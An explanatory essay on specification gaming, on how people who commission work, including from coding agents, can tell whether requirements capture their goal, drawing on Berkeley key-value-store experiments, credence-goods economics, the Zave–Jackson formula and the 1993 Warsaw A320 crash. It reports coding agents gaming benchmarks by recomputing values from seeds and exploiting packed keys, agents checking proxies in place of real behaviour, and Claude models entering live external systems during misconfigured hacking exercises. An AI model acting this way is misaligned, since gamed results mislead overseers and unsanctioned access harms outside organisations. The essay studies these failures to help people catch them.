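# Specification gaming when the author of the requirements cannot tell whether they capture the goal

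## Meeting the requirements and missing the goal

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the letter of a specification, or passes the checks that stand in for it, without achieving the goal behind it. It can arise wherever one party writes down what it wants and another does the work. The specification's author starts with a goal, the result he or she wants, such as a database that keeps whatever people put into it. Nobody can hand over a goal directly, so the author writes a specification made up of requirements, each stating something the finished work must do or be. A builder (a person, a firm or an AI system) works from the specification and hands over a delivery. Acceptance checks, which may be tests, measurements or inspections, then determine whether the delivery counts as done, but a delivery can pass them all and still be of no use to the person who asked for it.

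### A database that computed its answers

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described a clear case in 2026. His group was using coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little supervision, to build key-value stores from scratch. A key-value store is a simple database in which a program saves a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. According to *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), the agents worked from a specification of the properties the store must have, the hardware and memory it could use, and the traffic it should expect. They designed, wrote, measured and revised the store over repeated rounds to maximise throughput (operations per second).

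On one workload, throughput rose about sixfold after about twelve rounds without progress, and the new store passed the correctness checks. The size of the gain surprised a human reviewer, who opened the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers reads. The benchmark, a standard one for databases, contains no real data. It computes each value from the key and a small seed, and the agent had worked this out. The agent's store kept a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, then recomputed the value, byte for byte, on each read.

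The store was fast because it had, in effect, stopped storing data. An example specification in the same paper has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values alone would take up 25 GB, so the store would have to use the disk, while the seeds would take up 4 GB and fit in memory.

Liu and colleagues had picked key-value stores partly because correctness there can be checked by comparing bytes. They expected such a simple check to leave little room for sham improvements, but it still measured something other than the goal. The goal was a store that people can trust with any data. The requirement was that a read return the last value written, as fast as possible, and the acceptance check compared bytes on values that a formula had produced. On ordinary data, which no formula produces, the store would have lost the data and the sixfold gain would have disappeared.

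### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification ("am I building the product right?") from validation ("am I building the right product?"), and the two questions have different answers for this store. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* takes this wording from Boehm. The usual reference for the distinction is his *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), though he had already given a conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*, in 1979.

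Verification checks whether the delivery meets the specification, while validation checks whether the delivery, and so the specification, serves the goal. Anyone who has the specification and the delivery can do the verification, including a machine or a hired stranger. Validation requires someone who knows what the author wanted, much of which may never have been written down. It can start before anything is delivered, since it includes checking the specification itself against actual needs, as the software-testing textbook by Pezze and Young explains.

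In practice, people blur the terms "verification" and "validation". The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on the Space Shuttle's software, distinguishes them as Boehm did but notes that practitioners no longer try to keep the two activities apart. The 2004 edition of the engineering standard IEEE 1012, as reproduced on the US Department of Energy's *Validation* page, combines them in its definition of validation. That definition covers solving the right problem under proper assumptions, but also whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is Boehm's verification. An author who hears that a builder has "validated" a delivery therefore learns little until the builder says what it was validated against.

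### Where the chain can break

An accepted delivery can miss the goal because the requirements don't capture the goal, because the assumptions about the world are false, or because the check doesn't measure the requirement. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), from the same Berkeley group, calls these the requirement gap, the model gap and the evaluation gap.

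The requirement gap is the difference between what the responsible people want and what they have written down. It can arise from omissions, ambiguity or conflicting requirements, or because people come to want something else. Liu and colleagues found an omission after they specified an "8 GB memory budget". The first workable store took up all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within thirty seconds of the test. Nobody had written that a store should leave itself room to work, since any engineer would have assumed it. Once the specification had a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% of the memory free. The evaluation caught this fault at once, but that did not happen in another case that Krentsel and colleagues list, where an optimiser was meant to balance load among the "experts", the specialised sub-networks of a large AI model. It improved the balance score by sending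 some experts no traffic at all, because the objective did not require every expert to receive some.

The model gap is the difference between the conditions that the author or tester assumes and those the delivered work will meet. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI model.) Requirements achieve a goal only if the assumptions behind them are true, so even a flawless requirement can fail. In another of the Berkeley runs, the test data came from a real trace of traffic at Meta, in which the keys were closely packed whole numbers. The agent dropped the usual machinery for finding a key's place in memory and used the number itself as the address. The store became much faster, but it would have returned wrong answers without warning for almost any other set of keys. Liu and colleagues suggest scrambling the keys in the test, but only if real keys will not be closely packed.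 If they will be, the author should write that into the specification, and the same code then counts as legitimate tailoring. Reading the code cannot show whether it is a shortcut or a good design, because that depends on the keys the store will receive in use.

False assumptions can do damage well beyond a broken database. Krentsel and colleagues also cite an incident at the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models were told in their prompts for hacking exercises that they had no internet connection. In three of the 141,006 runs that the company reviewed, a misconfigured environment did give them a connection, and the models got into the live systems of three organisations while treating them as part of the exercise.

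The evaluation gap occurs when the check accepts a delivery that violates a written requirement even under the assumed conditions, usually because the tests cover only some of the cases. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real programming tasks, 7.8% of the patches that counted as correct failed the software developers' own tests, according to an audit that Krentsel and colleagues cite.

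Agents that check their own work often check the wrong thing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examines every failed run and reports that in 75.3% of them the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would actually do or tested a proxy, such as a helper routine or a stub. In one example, an internal merge routine passed the agent's test, but the live service's behavior did not change. The figure covers only failed runs, so it does not show how many successful runs relied on equally poor checks. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe a related problem in which one agent writes both the program and its tests from a single misreading of the specification, so the two agree with each other but are both wrong.

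Of these gaps, only the evaluation gap can in principle be closed for good. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a sound mathematical proof closes it for a fixed set of requirements and assumptions, because the proof covers every case the assumptions allow. The proof does not narrow the other gaps. Even if the assumptions are widened, the question remains whether the wider ones are true. People can also often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the requirement behind their judgement. Krentsel and colleagues admit that it had not occurred to them to write that a store must store things. They allow exceptions for narrow, bounded tasks. If people only want an 8-bit adder to give the right sum for every pair of inputs, a specification can capture that completely, though it will not cover heat or power consumption. The argument is informal, but it is hard to see how to avoid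 its conclusion for typical projects, where some wants are unspoken and conditions change.

Krentsel and colleagues classify the key-value store as an example of both the requirement gap and the model gap, since the specification did not require it to store arbitrary values and the benchmark supplied predictable ones. The first classification is debatable, because the example specification in the earlier paper requires a read to return the last value written, and no store can do that for arbitrary values without keeping them in some form. On that reading, the requirement was adequate and the predictable test values were the only problem.

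The repairs suggest why it is still worth checking both the specification and the benchmark. Adding a sentence about storage to the specification would have changed nothing as long as the benchmark still accepted recomputed values. Making the values unpredictable would have blocked this shortcut, but the next person to build a test from the same specification could have made the same mistake. The gaps are more useful as a list of places to look than as categories that every failure must fit.

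### Gaming without bad intent

The term "specification gaming" comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs are trained by trial and error on a numerical reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, applied it to behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead.

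The arm did not cheat, and a builder that delivers something useless need not have cheated either. Krentsel and colleagues state that such failures require neither deception nor intent, and Liu and colleagues say their own agent did exactly what the set-up required. The failures arise because the agent tries many candidates and keeps whichever scores best on a fixed check. If the check does not detect the omission, a candidate that leaves out a demanding part of the job, such as holding 25 GB of values, has an advantage over every candidate that does the whole job. The search therefore tends to favour candidates that exploit gaps in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A specification that worked well with one builder may therefore fail with a better one.

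Human builders have some protection against this because they also consider things nobody wrote down when they read requirements. Krentsel and colleagues expect that a human expert would have rejected a store that stores nothing, whatever its score. This guess is plausible, but it does not extend to everyone who works for a measured reward. Krakovna and colleagues mention the student who copies the homework and gets the mark without learning the material.

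A misunderstanding can also produce a delivery that meets the letter of the requirements but misses the goal. Specification gaming in the wide sense covers any such delivery, whatever the builder intended, if anything. Krentsel and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly, for cases in which optimisation selected a delivery because it exploited a gap, and they exclude ordinary bugs that slip past the tests. An honest builder is not enough to protect the author of the requirements. The Berkeley group caught its problem because a reviewer knew that a sixfold gain was odd and could read the code, and an author from outside the field may be able to do neither.

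### A clinic and its backup

Suppose that the manager of a medical clinic commissions a nightly backup of the appointment records. The clinic is invented, but the commission is of an everyday kind. The manager's goal concerns what happens after a loss of data:

- the clinic works again within four hours;
- it loses at most one day of bookings;
- nothing leaks.

The manager knows how a clinic runs and little about databases, and writes down three requirements that sound like a backup:

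- the system writes a backup file every night;
- the job ends by 6 a.m.;
- a status page shows green.

The system can meet all three requirements even when the clinic could restore nothing from its backups. Suppose the builder delivers a backup job that works on the day of the handover. Some weeks later, an update to the appointment program changes the access permissions, and the backup job can still read the names of the tables but not the bookings in them. It keeps writing a file every night, with the column headings and no appointments. With almost nothing to copy, it finishes in a few seconds, long before 6 a.m. The status page turns green whenever it finds a file with the right date, so it is green every morning. In the autumn the disk fails, a technician opens the latest file, and the calendar is empty. Any older files that still hold bookings are months out of date. The system met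 every requirement every night, and nobody tried to deceive the manager.

The chain broke at the requirements and at the assumptions. There was no requirement that the bookings could be restored, within four hours or at all, and none about leaks, so a good copy on an open server would also have passed. The manager and the builder both assumed that the job would always be able to read the bookings, which stopped being true after the update. The requirement for the green light was also too weak. The manager took the light as a sign that the bookings were safe, but the requirement covered only a colour on a page and left the builder to decide what the colour meant. There was no evaluation gap, because the delivery met every requirement the manager had written down. There would have been one if the manager had also required every file to contain all the bookings but still relied on the same light,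 which would have shown green even when a file broke that requirement.

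## Deciding which parts of the result you can judge

The clinic manager could have discovered the empty calendar on any morning by loading the latest backup into the appointment program. This check would not have revealed a leak, because a backup restores equally well whether or not strangers can copy it. Before writing any requirements, authors should separate the parts of their goal they can check from those they cannot, since a requirement does little good if they cannot tell whether the delivery meets it. People disagree about how much an outsider can find out.

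### The client who does not notice

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gave a pessimistic answer in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts with a comedy sketch, "The Expert", in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that drawing them is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this usually happens when people commission mental work they could not do themselves, and that the main obstacle is the client's ignorance.

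A client who does not understand the field does not know what to ask for, what is possible or even what makes sense. A well-meaning expert may ignore the incoherent parts of the request and guess what the client needs, but the guess can be wrong. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the post, suggested that the expert could have drawn a line in red ink and gone over it in transparent ink. Wentworth compared this to a genie who grants a wish as worded without giving the person what they wanted, which is specification gaming.

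The client also has to choose the expert. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic on this point, because it starts with a competent expert already in the room. He quotes the essayist Paul Graham on the "design paradox". Managers without taste cannot make their company's products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because they will not recognise one. They cannot judge a portfolio, and awards and past jobs depend more on fashion and connections than on ability. Graham blames this for the ugliness of American cars. Wentworth expects the same difficulty with AI systems, where the client chooses which behaviour to prompt or reward. A client who cannot tell expert answers from confident nonsense cannot reliably reward the expert ones.

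Even a competent expert's report can mislead a client who does not know how to interpret it. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss concludes that the model isn't lying and trusts the answer. But the text that usually follows such a question on the internet has no particular connection with how this action will turn out. Wentworth expects real mistakes of this kind to be subtler.

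These failures are hard to repair because the client often does not notice them. People normally deal with a bad delivery by seeing what went wrong, fixing it and trying again, but a client who sees nothing wrong never starts. Wentworth claims that ignorance and missed failures tend to go together, not that ignorant clients always miss their failures. The qualification matters because a client who can at least see that the delivery is useless can reword the request or dismiss the builder, however badly the first attempt went.

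### Checking without being able to do the work

Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument proves far too much. Most white-collar jobs, he noted, are mental work done at someone else's request, which works because people can often be confident that a job was done correctly without being able to do it. Vanessa Kosoy made the same point in a later review of the post. She wrote that if checking were generally no easier than producing, someone with a correct solution to the alignment problem could convince no more people than someone with a wrong one, and she doesn't think we live in such a world. Holden Karnofsky added that non-experts work productively with experts all the time, and that the sketch is a parody.

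Wentworth replied that most successful outsourcing falls under at least one of three exceptions:

- the buyer could have done the work, like his own former boss at a software start-up;
- the product is highly standardised, like a simple mortgage or will;
- the buyer only needs to keep up appearances in front of other non-experts.

He thinks standardisation helps because experts in an established trade can spot each other's mistakes even when clients cannot. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. He also said he was describing the default, and that mildly disappointing results are more common than total failures.

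Paulson answered that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone, nor the head of Boeing a modern plane. Wentworth then restated his condition: the buyer should be able to do any single piece of the job, down to the level of standard parts, but need not be able to do all of it. He agreed that Cook could not do this, guessed that Steve Jobs basically could, and supposed that Boeing's planes are probably "wildly suboptimal" as a result. This reply is weak because a plane that carries its passengers safely has served its purpose even if a better one was possible, and because Wentworth offers guesses about the executives rather than evidence. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who sided with him on another point, also thought he was overstating this one.

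A commenter called DirectedEvolution distinguished good cases from bad ones more precisely by separating how hard a thing is to build from how hard it is to evaluate. Hardly anyone could have built Apollo 11, but everyone could see the astronauts land on the Moon and come home. DirectedEvolution argued that a non-expert can commission a project if its success is easy to see, the non-expert can describe the result and offer a believable reward for it, and a group of experts can achieve it. Louis XV could offer money and honours for a smallpox vaccine, but he had no standard way to find out whether a medicine worked. Wentworth said he roughly agreed.

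Simon Fischer raised the case closest to this subject, a client who orders a software feature and clicks around in the program to see whether it works. Wentworth replied that his uncle, who is in the septic business, paid someone to build a simple app for tracking customers, and the app is a mess. Fischer pointed out that people can recognise slow, buggy software without being able to code, and Wentworth conceded that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not tell good developers from bad ones beforehand, and could not afford to pay a series of them to build the whole app until he found a good one. Wentworth also suspects that his uncle doesn't realise how much better the app could have been. Fischer did not accept that these practical difficulties support such a general claim. He thought trouble arises when the client cannot specify or verify a solution, whether or not the client could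 have produced it. Wentworth called this fair. He remained confident that the sketch points to something real and common, but was less sure that he had explained it properly.

The critics seem right that being unable to do the work is not in itself the obstacle. Wentworth's argument still holds for whatever the client cannot see or does not know to ask about, and a single delivery usually contains some parts the client can judge and some they can't. The uncle noticed the slow screens, but he probably would not have noticed if the app had stored his customers' addresses where anyone could read them. A commenter called aysja warned that any aspect of a solution that people cannot measure or do not understand can be exploited. Having three AI builders make the same small app may cost the uncle little, but trying again only helps with the faults he notices.

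Wentworth advises clients to learn more about the field. He considered better user interfaces as an alternative, but designing one also requires an expert who knows which mistakes it should prevent. Clients don't have to become experts to benefit from learning, because understanding a little more usually makes them somewhat more likely to catch an error.

### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for things whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Shoppers can judge clothes by inspecting them before paying and a wine by drinking it, but a car owner whose engine runs again cannot tell whether it needed all the parts on the bill. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011)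 lists providing software among the prime examples, along with repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

The literature uses the term "credence good" for two different situations. A car owner can see that the problem has gone but not whether the repair was the right one. People who buy dolphin-friendly tuna know what they want but cannot see whether the tin contains it. The clinic's backup involves both. The manager can see whether the backup restores the bookings, but not whether the system needed the expensive storage that the builder recommended. Confidentiality is closer to the second situation, because the manager knows that the records should stay private but cannot see whether they do.

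A dishonest expert can cheat in three ways: doing too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), doing more than it needs (overtreatment), or billing for work they never did (overcharging). *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains how a safeguard against one kind of cheating can leave room for another. If customers pay only when the car runs, a dishonest mechanic will make the small repair and bill for the large one. If they also ask to see the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work they didn't do but may replace parts that were fine.

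Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that market prices can nevertheless keep experts honest, under three conditions:

- the customers are alike;
- diagnosis and repair are so much cheaper together that a customer stays with the expert who made the diagnosis;
- the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided, or a liability rule protects the customer from getting too little.

The last condition requires only one of the two safeguards. "Verifiability" here means that the customer can see what the expert did, but not necessarily whether it was needed. It protects the customer through prices. Suppose a small repair costs the mechanic 2 and a large one 6. A mechanic who charges 6 for the small repair and 10 for the large one earns 4 either way, and so gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. Customers should prefer a mechanic with such prices, so mechanics should offer them.

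### A laboratory market with 936 students

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students. They divided the students into groups of four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer needed either a cheap treatment or an expensive one, with equal probability, and only the seller found out which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one cost 6. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer and an insufficient one was worth nothing. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

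The experimenters switched four safeguards on and off in every combination, which made 16 versions of the market. Under liability, sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment. Under verifiability, they had to charge the price of the treatment they had actually provided. Reputation allowed buyers to recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition allowed them to choose among all four sellers. These are the results for seven of the versions:

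| Safeguards in force | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment when the buyer needed the expensive treatment | Share of the possible gains achieved | Buyer's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | ruled out | 84% | 2.12 |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% | 1.21 |
| Verifiability and competition | 88% | 53% | 34% | 2.18 |
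| Verifiability, competition and reputation | 93% | 36% | 46% | 2.59 |

Liability made by far the largest difference, but it also raised the average price buyers paid from 7.08 to 7.77 points. Verifiability alone had almost no effect, although the theory had predicted that it would work as well as liability. Equal margins would have removed sellers' temptation to cheat, but only about 4% of their offers had them.

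Reputation brought sellers more customers but did not improve the treatment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it may even make buyers too trusting. They contrast their result with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation had a large effect but buyers always detected cheating. Competition lowered prices (from 7.08 to 5.35 points without other safeguards) but did not reduce undertreatment. In the market with no safeguards, 27% of sellers still provided the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds.

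The figure for liability needs careful interpretation because the rules of the game made undertreatment impossible. The experiment therefore measures the value of a guarantee that never fails, and Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are hard to arrange outside the laboratory. A court must be able to establish the outcome, which often depends partly on what the buyer did. Buyers in the experiment also had an easier task than buyers in many real commissions, because they saw their points after every round and could work out whether the treatment had been sufficient. Someone who commissions confidential storage gets no such feedback.

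### Which safeguards work on an AI builder

The economic models describe sellers who profit from cheating. A coding agent doesn't profit from it but can still undertreat, as the Berkeley agent did when it optimized for speed and produced a store that saved no data. Applying the experiment to AI builders therefore takes some guesswork, and some of its safeguards transfer better than others.

Liability is the hardest to get. An AI system owns nothing and cannot compensate anyone, so a person or firm has to guarantee the work, such as a developer who uses a coding agent. An author who uses the agent directly has a guarantor only if the vendor's contract provides one. The guarantee also has to cover something both sides can verify. A firm can promise the clinic that its bookings will be back within four hours, because anyone can time a restore. A promise that nothing will leak is worth less,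 because a leak may never be discovered, and if it is, the firm may blame a receptionist's careless password.

The other safeguards are easy to arrange. Software can give the author a complete record of every command an agent runs and every line it changes. Several systems can attempt the same task, and a vendor with many customers has a reputation to lose. The author would then be in roughly the position of the buyers in the last row of the table, who still received an insufficient treatment in 36% of the cases where they needed the expensive one. That percentage doesn't measure how often AI systems fail, but it is a reason not to rely on full records and a choice of vendors instead of judging the work. Records are also of limited use to an author who cannot read code.

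Another possibility is to separate diagnosis from treatment, as many countries do when they stop doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) studies a market in which payment can depend only on the buyer's own report of how things went. It finds that the best possible outcome is always attainable if the buyer can contract with one party for the diagnosis and another for the treatment. This is easy to arrange with AI systems, since one can specify what the clinic needs and another can build it. Separating the two tasks removes the incentive to recommend whatever is most convenient to build, but it leaves any errors that both systems share, and two systems with similar training may well misread the same sentence in the same way.

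### People who commission software without being engineers

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) says that many users of coding agents are not engineers and simply describe what they need. It cites Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Zoe Hitzig and colleagues, 2026), which analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

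A language model read each transcript, inferred the user's occupation where it could, and judged whether the session had succeeded. For "verified" success, it also required at least one concrete sign, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%.

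Knowing the subject of the task made more difference than being a programmer. The model rated users as novices or experts at the particular task, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it gets an unusual case wrong. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which fits Wentworth's view that partial knowledge helps. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a similar pattern in medicine, from a Swiss study which found that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major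 operations.

These numbers do not settle the dispute about ignorant clients. Anthropic did not observe whether the software worked in real life, and software can pass its tests without meeting the goal. A session can count as a verified success because the user says they are pleased with a program that is in fact useless, so the failures that worry Wentworth most would go uncounted or even raise the success rate. The same model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one of its signs of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the other way round. A session that went well for other reasons might therefore have made its user look more expert. The comparison did hold constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

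### Sorting the clinic's goal

The clinic manager is an expert on bookings and a novice on access rights, so how much the manager can judge differs from one part of the goal to the next. The first step of the procedure is to take each part in turn and ask how the author would find out, and when, if the delivery failed on it. There are four possible answers:

- **By using the delivery.** The author can bring about the relevant situation and recognise a good result.
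- **By asking an outside expert.** The evidence already exists, but reading it takes training.
- **Late or rarely.** Anyone would recognise the failure, but it may take months or an unusual event to appear.
- **Not at all for now.** No test exists yet, or the answer depends on facts that nobody has.

Most parts of a goal belong under more than one heading, and the author has to split them until each piece has a place. The manager's table might look like this:

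| Part of the goal | Manager sees by using it | Outside expert could judge | Shows only late or rarely | Nobody can judge now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic works again within four hours | Whether a trial restore on a spare computer brings the calendar back, and how long it takes | Whether the trial resembles a real breakdown, in which the old computer and its passwords may be gone | Whether restoring still works after an update to the appointment program | Whether a version of the program that does not exist yet will open today's files |
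| It loses at most one day of bookings | Whether yesterday's bookings are in the restored calendar | Whether the job also copies changes that staff make while it is running | Whether the job fails on unusual nights, such as when the disk is full | Which changes to the clinic's systems will break the job in future |
| Nothing leaks | Almost nothing, since a leaking backup restores normally | Who can open the files, whether they are encrypted and who holds the key | Whether someone has copied them, if that ever comes to light | Whether the storage software has a flaw that no one has discovered |

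Restoring the bookings is in the first column only because the manager can rehearse it; otherwise it would belong in the third. The third column is worth checking for other events that the author can cause on purpose. For instance, the manager could have the restore repeated after each update, or have someone fill a test disk to see what the job does.

The fourth column can shrink too, though usually through somebody else's work. DirectedEvolution's example was the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, which was hard to develop but easy to evaluate because medicine now had clinical trials, which Louis XV lacked. Research on aligning AI systems much more capable than people may be the hardest case, since most of it belongs in this column today. The clinic's column is a short list of remaining risks. The manager can accept them or ask for less, for example by leaving the reasons for appointments out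 of the backup so that a leak would reveal less about patients.

Graham's paradox applies again in the second column, because the manager has to choose a security expert without knowing much about security. Wentworth's exceptions help to some extent, since a security review of a small system is more standardised than a custom-built backup, and other experts can check it. The reviewer should also have no part in building or selling the backup, for the same reason that a doctor should not own the pharmacy. The manager could then look for another expert to check the reviewer, and so on. When DirectedEvolution proposed something similar, checking other people's plans for how to check a solution, Wentworth answered that the client in the sketch should stop making such plans and draw some lines on paper.

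The clinic's manager can do the equivalent by sitting with the reviewer for an hour and watching whether an attempt to open a backup file from a receptionist's account fails. That moves one small part of confidentiality into the first column. For other ways of reaching the files, the manager still depends on the reviewer's judgement.

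## Writing down the goal and the assumptions behind each requirement

Once the manager has sorted out which parts of the goal can be inspected, the next step is to write down the beliefs that connect each requirement to that goal. A backup file helps the clinic only if it contains the bookings, the appointment program can load it, and it survives whatever destroys the originals. The manager believed all three without writing them down, so nobody asked whether they were true.

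### Specification, world and goal

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in software engineering, gave these beliefs a place in a formula in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They separate the machine, which is the computer system the builder will make, from its environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on their paper, defines the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to the project. The formula has three parts:

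- R, the requirements, describes the environment as people want it to be.
- K, the domain knowledge, describes the environment as it is, whatever the machine does.
- S, the specification, describes how the machine must behave, in enough detail for someone to build it.

The relation between them is:

S, K ⊢ R

The comma means "together with", and ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. If the machine meets S and K is true of the world, then R will come about.

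The word "requirement" can cause confusion because Zave and Jackson use it to mean a state of affairs in the world, which is the goal. The manager's sentence "the system writes a backup file every night" belongs to S instead. K is called "knowledge", but it consists of domain assumptions, which may be partly guesses when the author comes from outside the field.

One of their examples is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where the goal is that nobody gets in without paying. The machine can lock and unlock the barrier, but it can detect only coins and pushes on the barrier, not people. A sensible specification keeps the barrier locked until a coin drops and locks it again after one visitor has gone through. This achieves the goal only if nobody can push through a locked barrier and nobody gets in any other way. If a child crawls underneath, someone has entered without paying even though the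 machine met its specification.

Jackson distinguishes the two kinds of statement about the environment by their grammatical mood. Indicative statements describe what is already the case, and optative statements, which express wishes, describe what the machine must bring about. Authors can tell them apart by asking who has to make each sentence true. "The backup job can read the bookings" stays true only if somebody restores the job's permissions whenever an update changes them. If nobody has that task, the author has stated a wish as if it were a fact about the clinic's computers.

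A delivery can therefore satisfy S and still fail, either because K is false (the Berkeley group's model gap) or because R leaves out something people want (their requirement gap). A false K does not make failure certain, but it removes the reason to expect success. False assumptions are hard to notice when the damage is delayed. The clinic lost nothing when its permissions changed, and the damage came only when the disk failed in the autumn.

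Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". The name fits because the formula is used to check whether meeting S would achieve anything. Zave sums up the paper by saying the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements. This is encouraging for the clinic manager, who knows the clinic well enough to write R and check much of K.

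### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw after its braking system had worked as designed. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft had three means of slowing down on the ground, and its automatic systems released each of them only under certain conditions:

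| Braking device | Condition for releasing it | When it took effect, counted from the first contact with the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift) | The aircraft's weight compresses the shock absorbers on both main landing legs, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots (133 km/h) | Fully raised after 11 seconds |
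| Thrust reversers (which redirect the engines' thrust forwards) | The aircraft's weight compresses both shock absorbers | Started to move after 12 seconds, full power after 14 |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both legs turn faster than 80% of a reference speed that a computer works out | After about 13 seconds |

The conditions on the spoilers and reversers exist because opening either in flight could make an aircraft crash. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement R was that the devices should work whenever the aircraft was on the runway and never in the air. The specification S made their operation depend on the shock absorbers and the wheels. The assumption K, which connected the two, was that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both main legs or at least spins the wheels on both.

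This assumption failed on Flight 2904 in several ways. The crew had heard warnings of windshear (sudden changes in the wind), so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, and a tailwind added to their speed over the ground. They also landed with the right wing low to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start, but the left landing gear did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The pilot tried to brake during those nine seconds, without effect.

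Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) explains why neither signal came. At 149 knots the wings were still carrying about 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. That left about 9 tonnes on the wheels, while the two shock absorbers needed a combined 12.6. Even with the wings level, the devices would have stayed locked for about four seconds. The wheels could not provide the other signal because the worn tyres were sliding on a film of water instead of turning.

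When the left landing gear registered contact, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The Main Commission found no fault in the aircraft's condition. It named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they had landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit and could still have broken off the landing. It treated the braking logic as a limit on what the crew could do. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop, but the runway was 2,800 metres long. If contact by one main leg and the nose wheel had been enough to release the devices, the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,745 metres. A slower approach or a drier runway could also have prevented the crash, and Leyman thinks it pointless to single out one cause. According to the University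 of Bielefeld, he had been in charge of A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, so he was not a neutral judge of the design, but he did criticise it.

He criticises a speed margin that depended on both Airbus and Lufthansa. He calculated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed crews to add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left 3, in winds that could gust by more than that. A note beside the braking rule giving the approach speed it relied on would have let the airline see how much of the margin it was using.

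The Main Commission recommended that Airbus consider an emergency control that would let crews use the spoilers and reversers regardless of the sensor readings. Such a control would rest on its own assumption that the crew knows whether the aircraft is on the ground. The pilots of Flight 2904 believed that both main landing gear legs had touched down when only one had.

### The requirement nobody thinks of writing

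The A320's designers at least knew they needed a rule for telling ground from air. Often the decisive requirement is missing because nobody imagined that the builder might do otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, rapidly moving it away from the centre.

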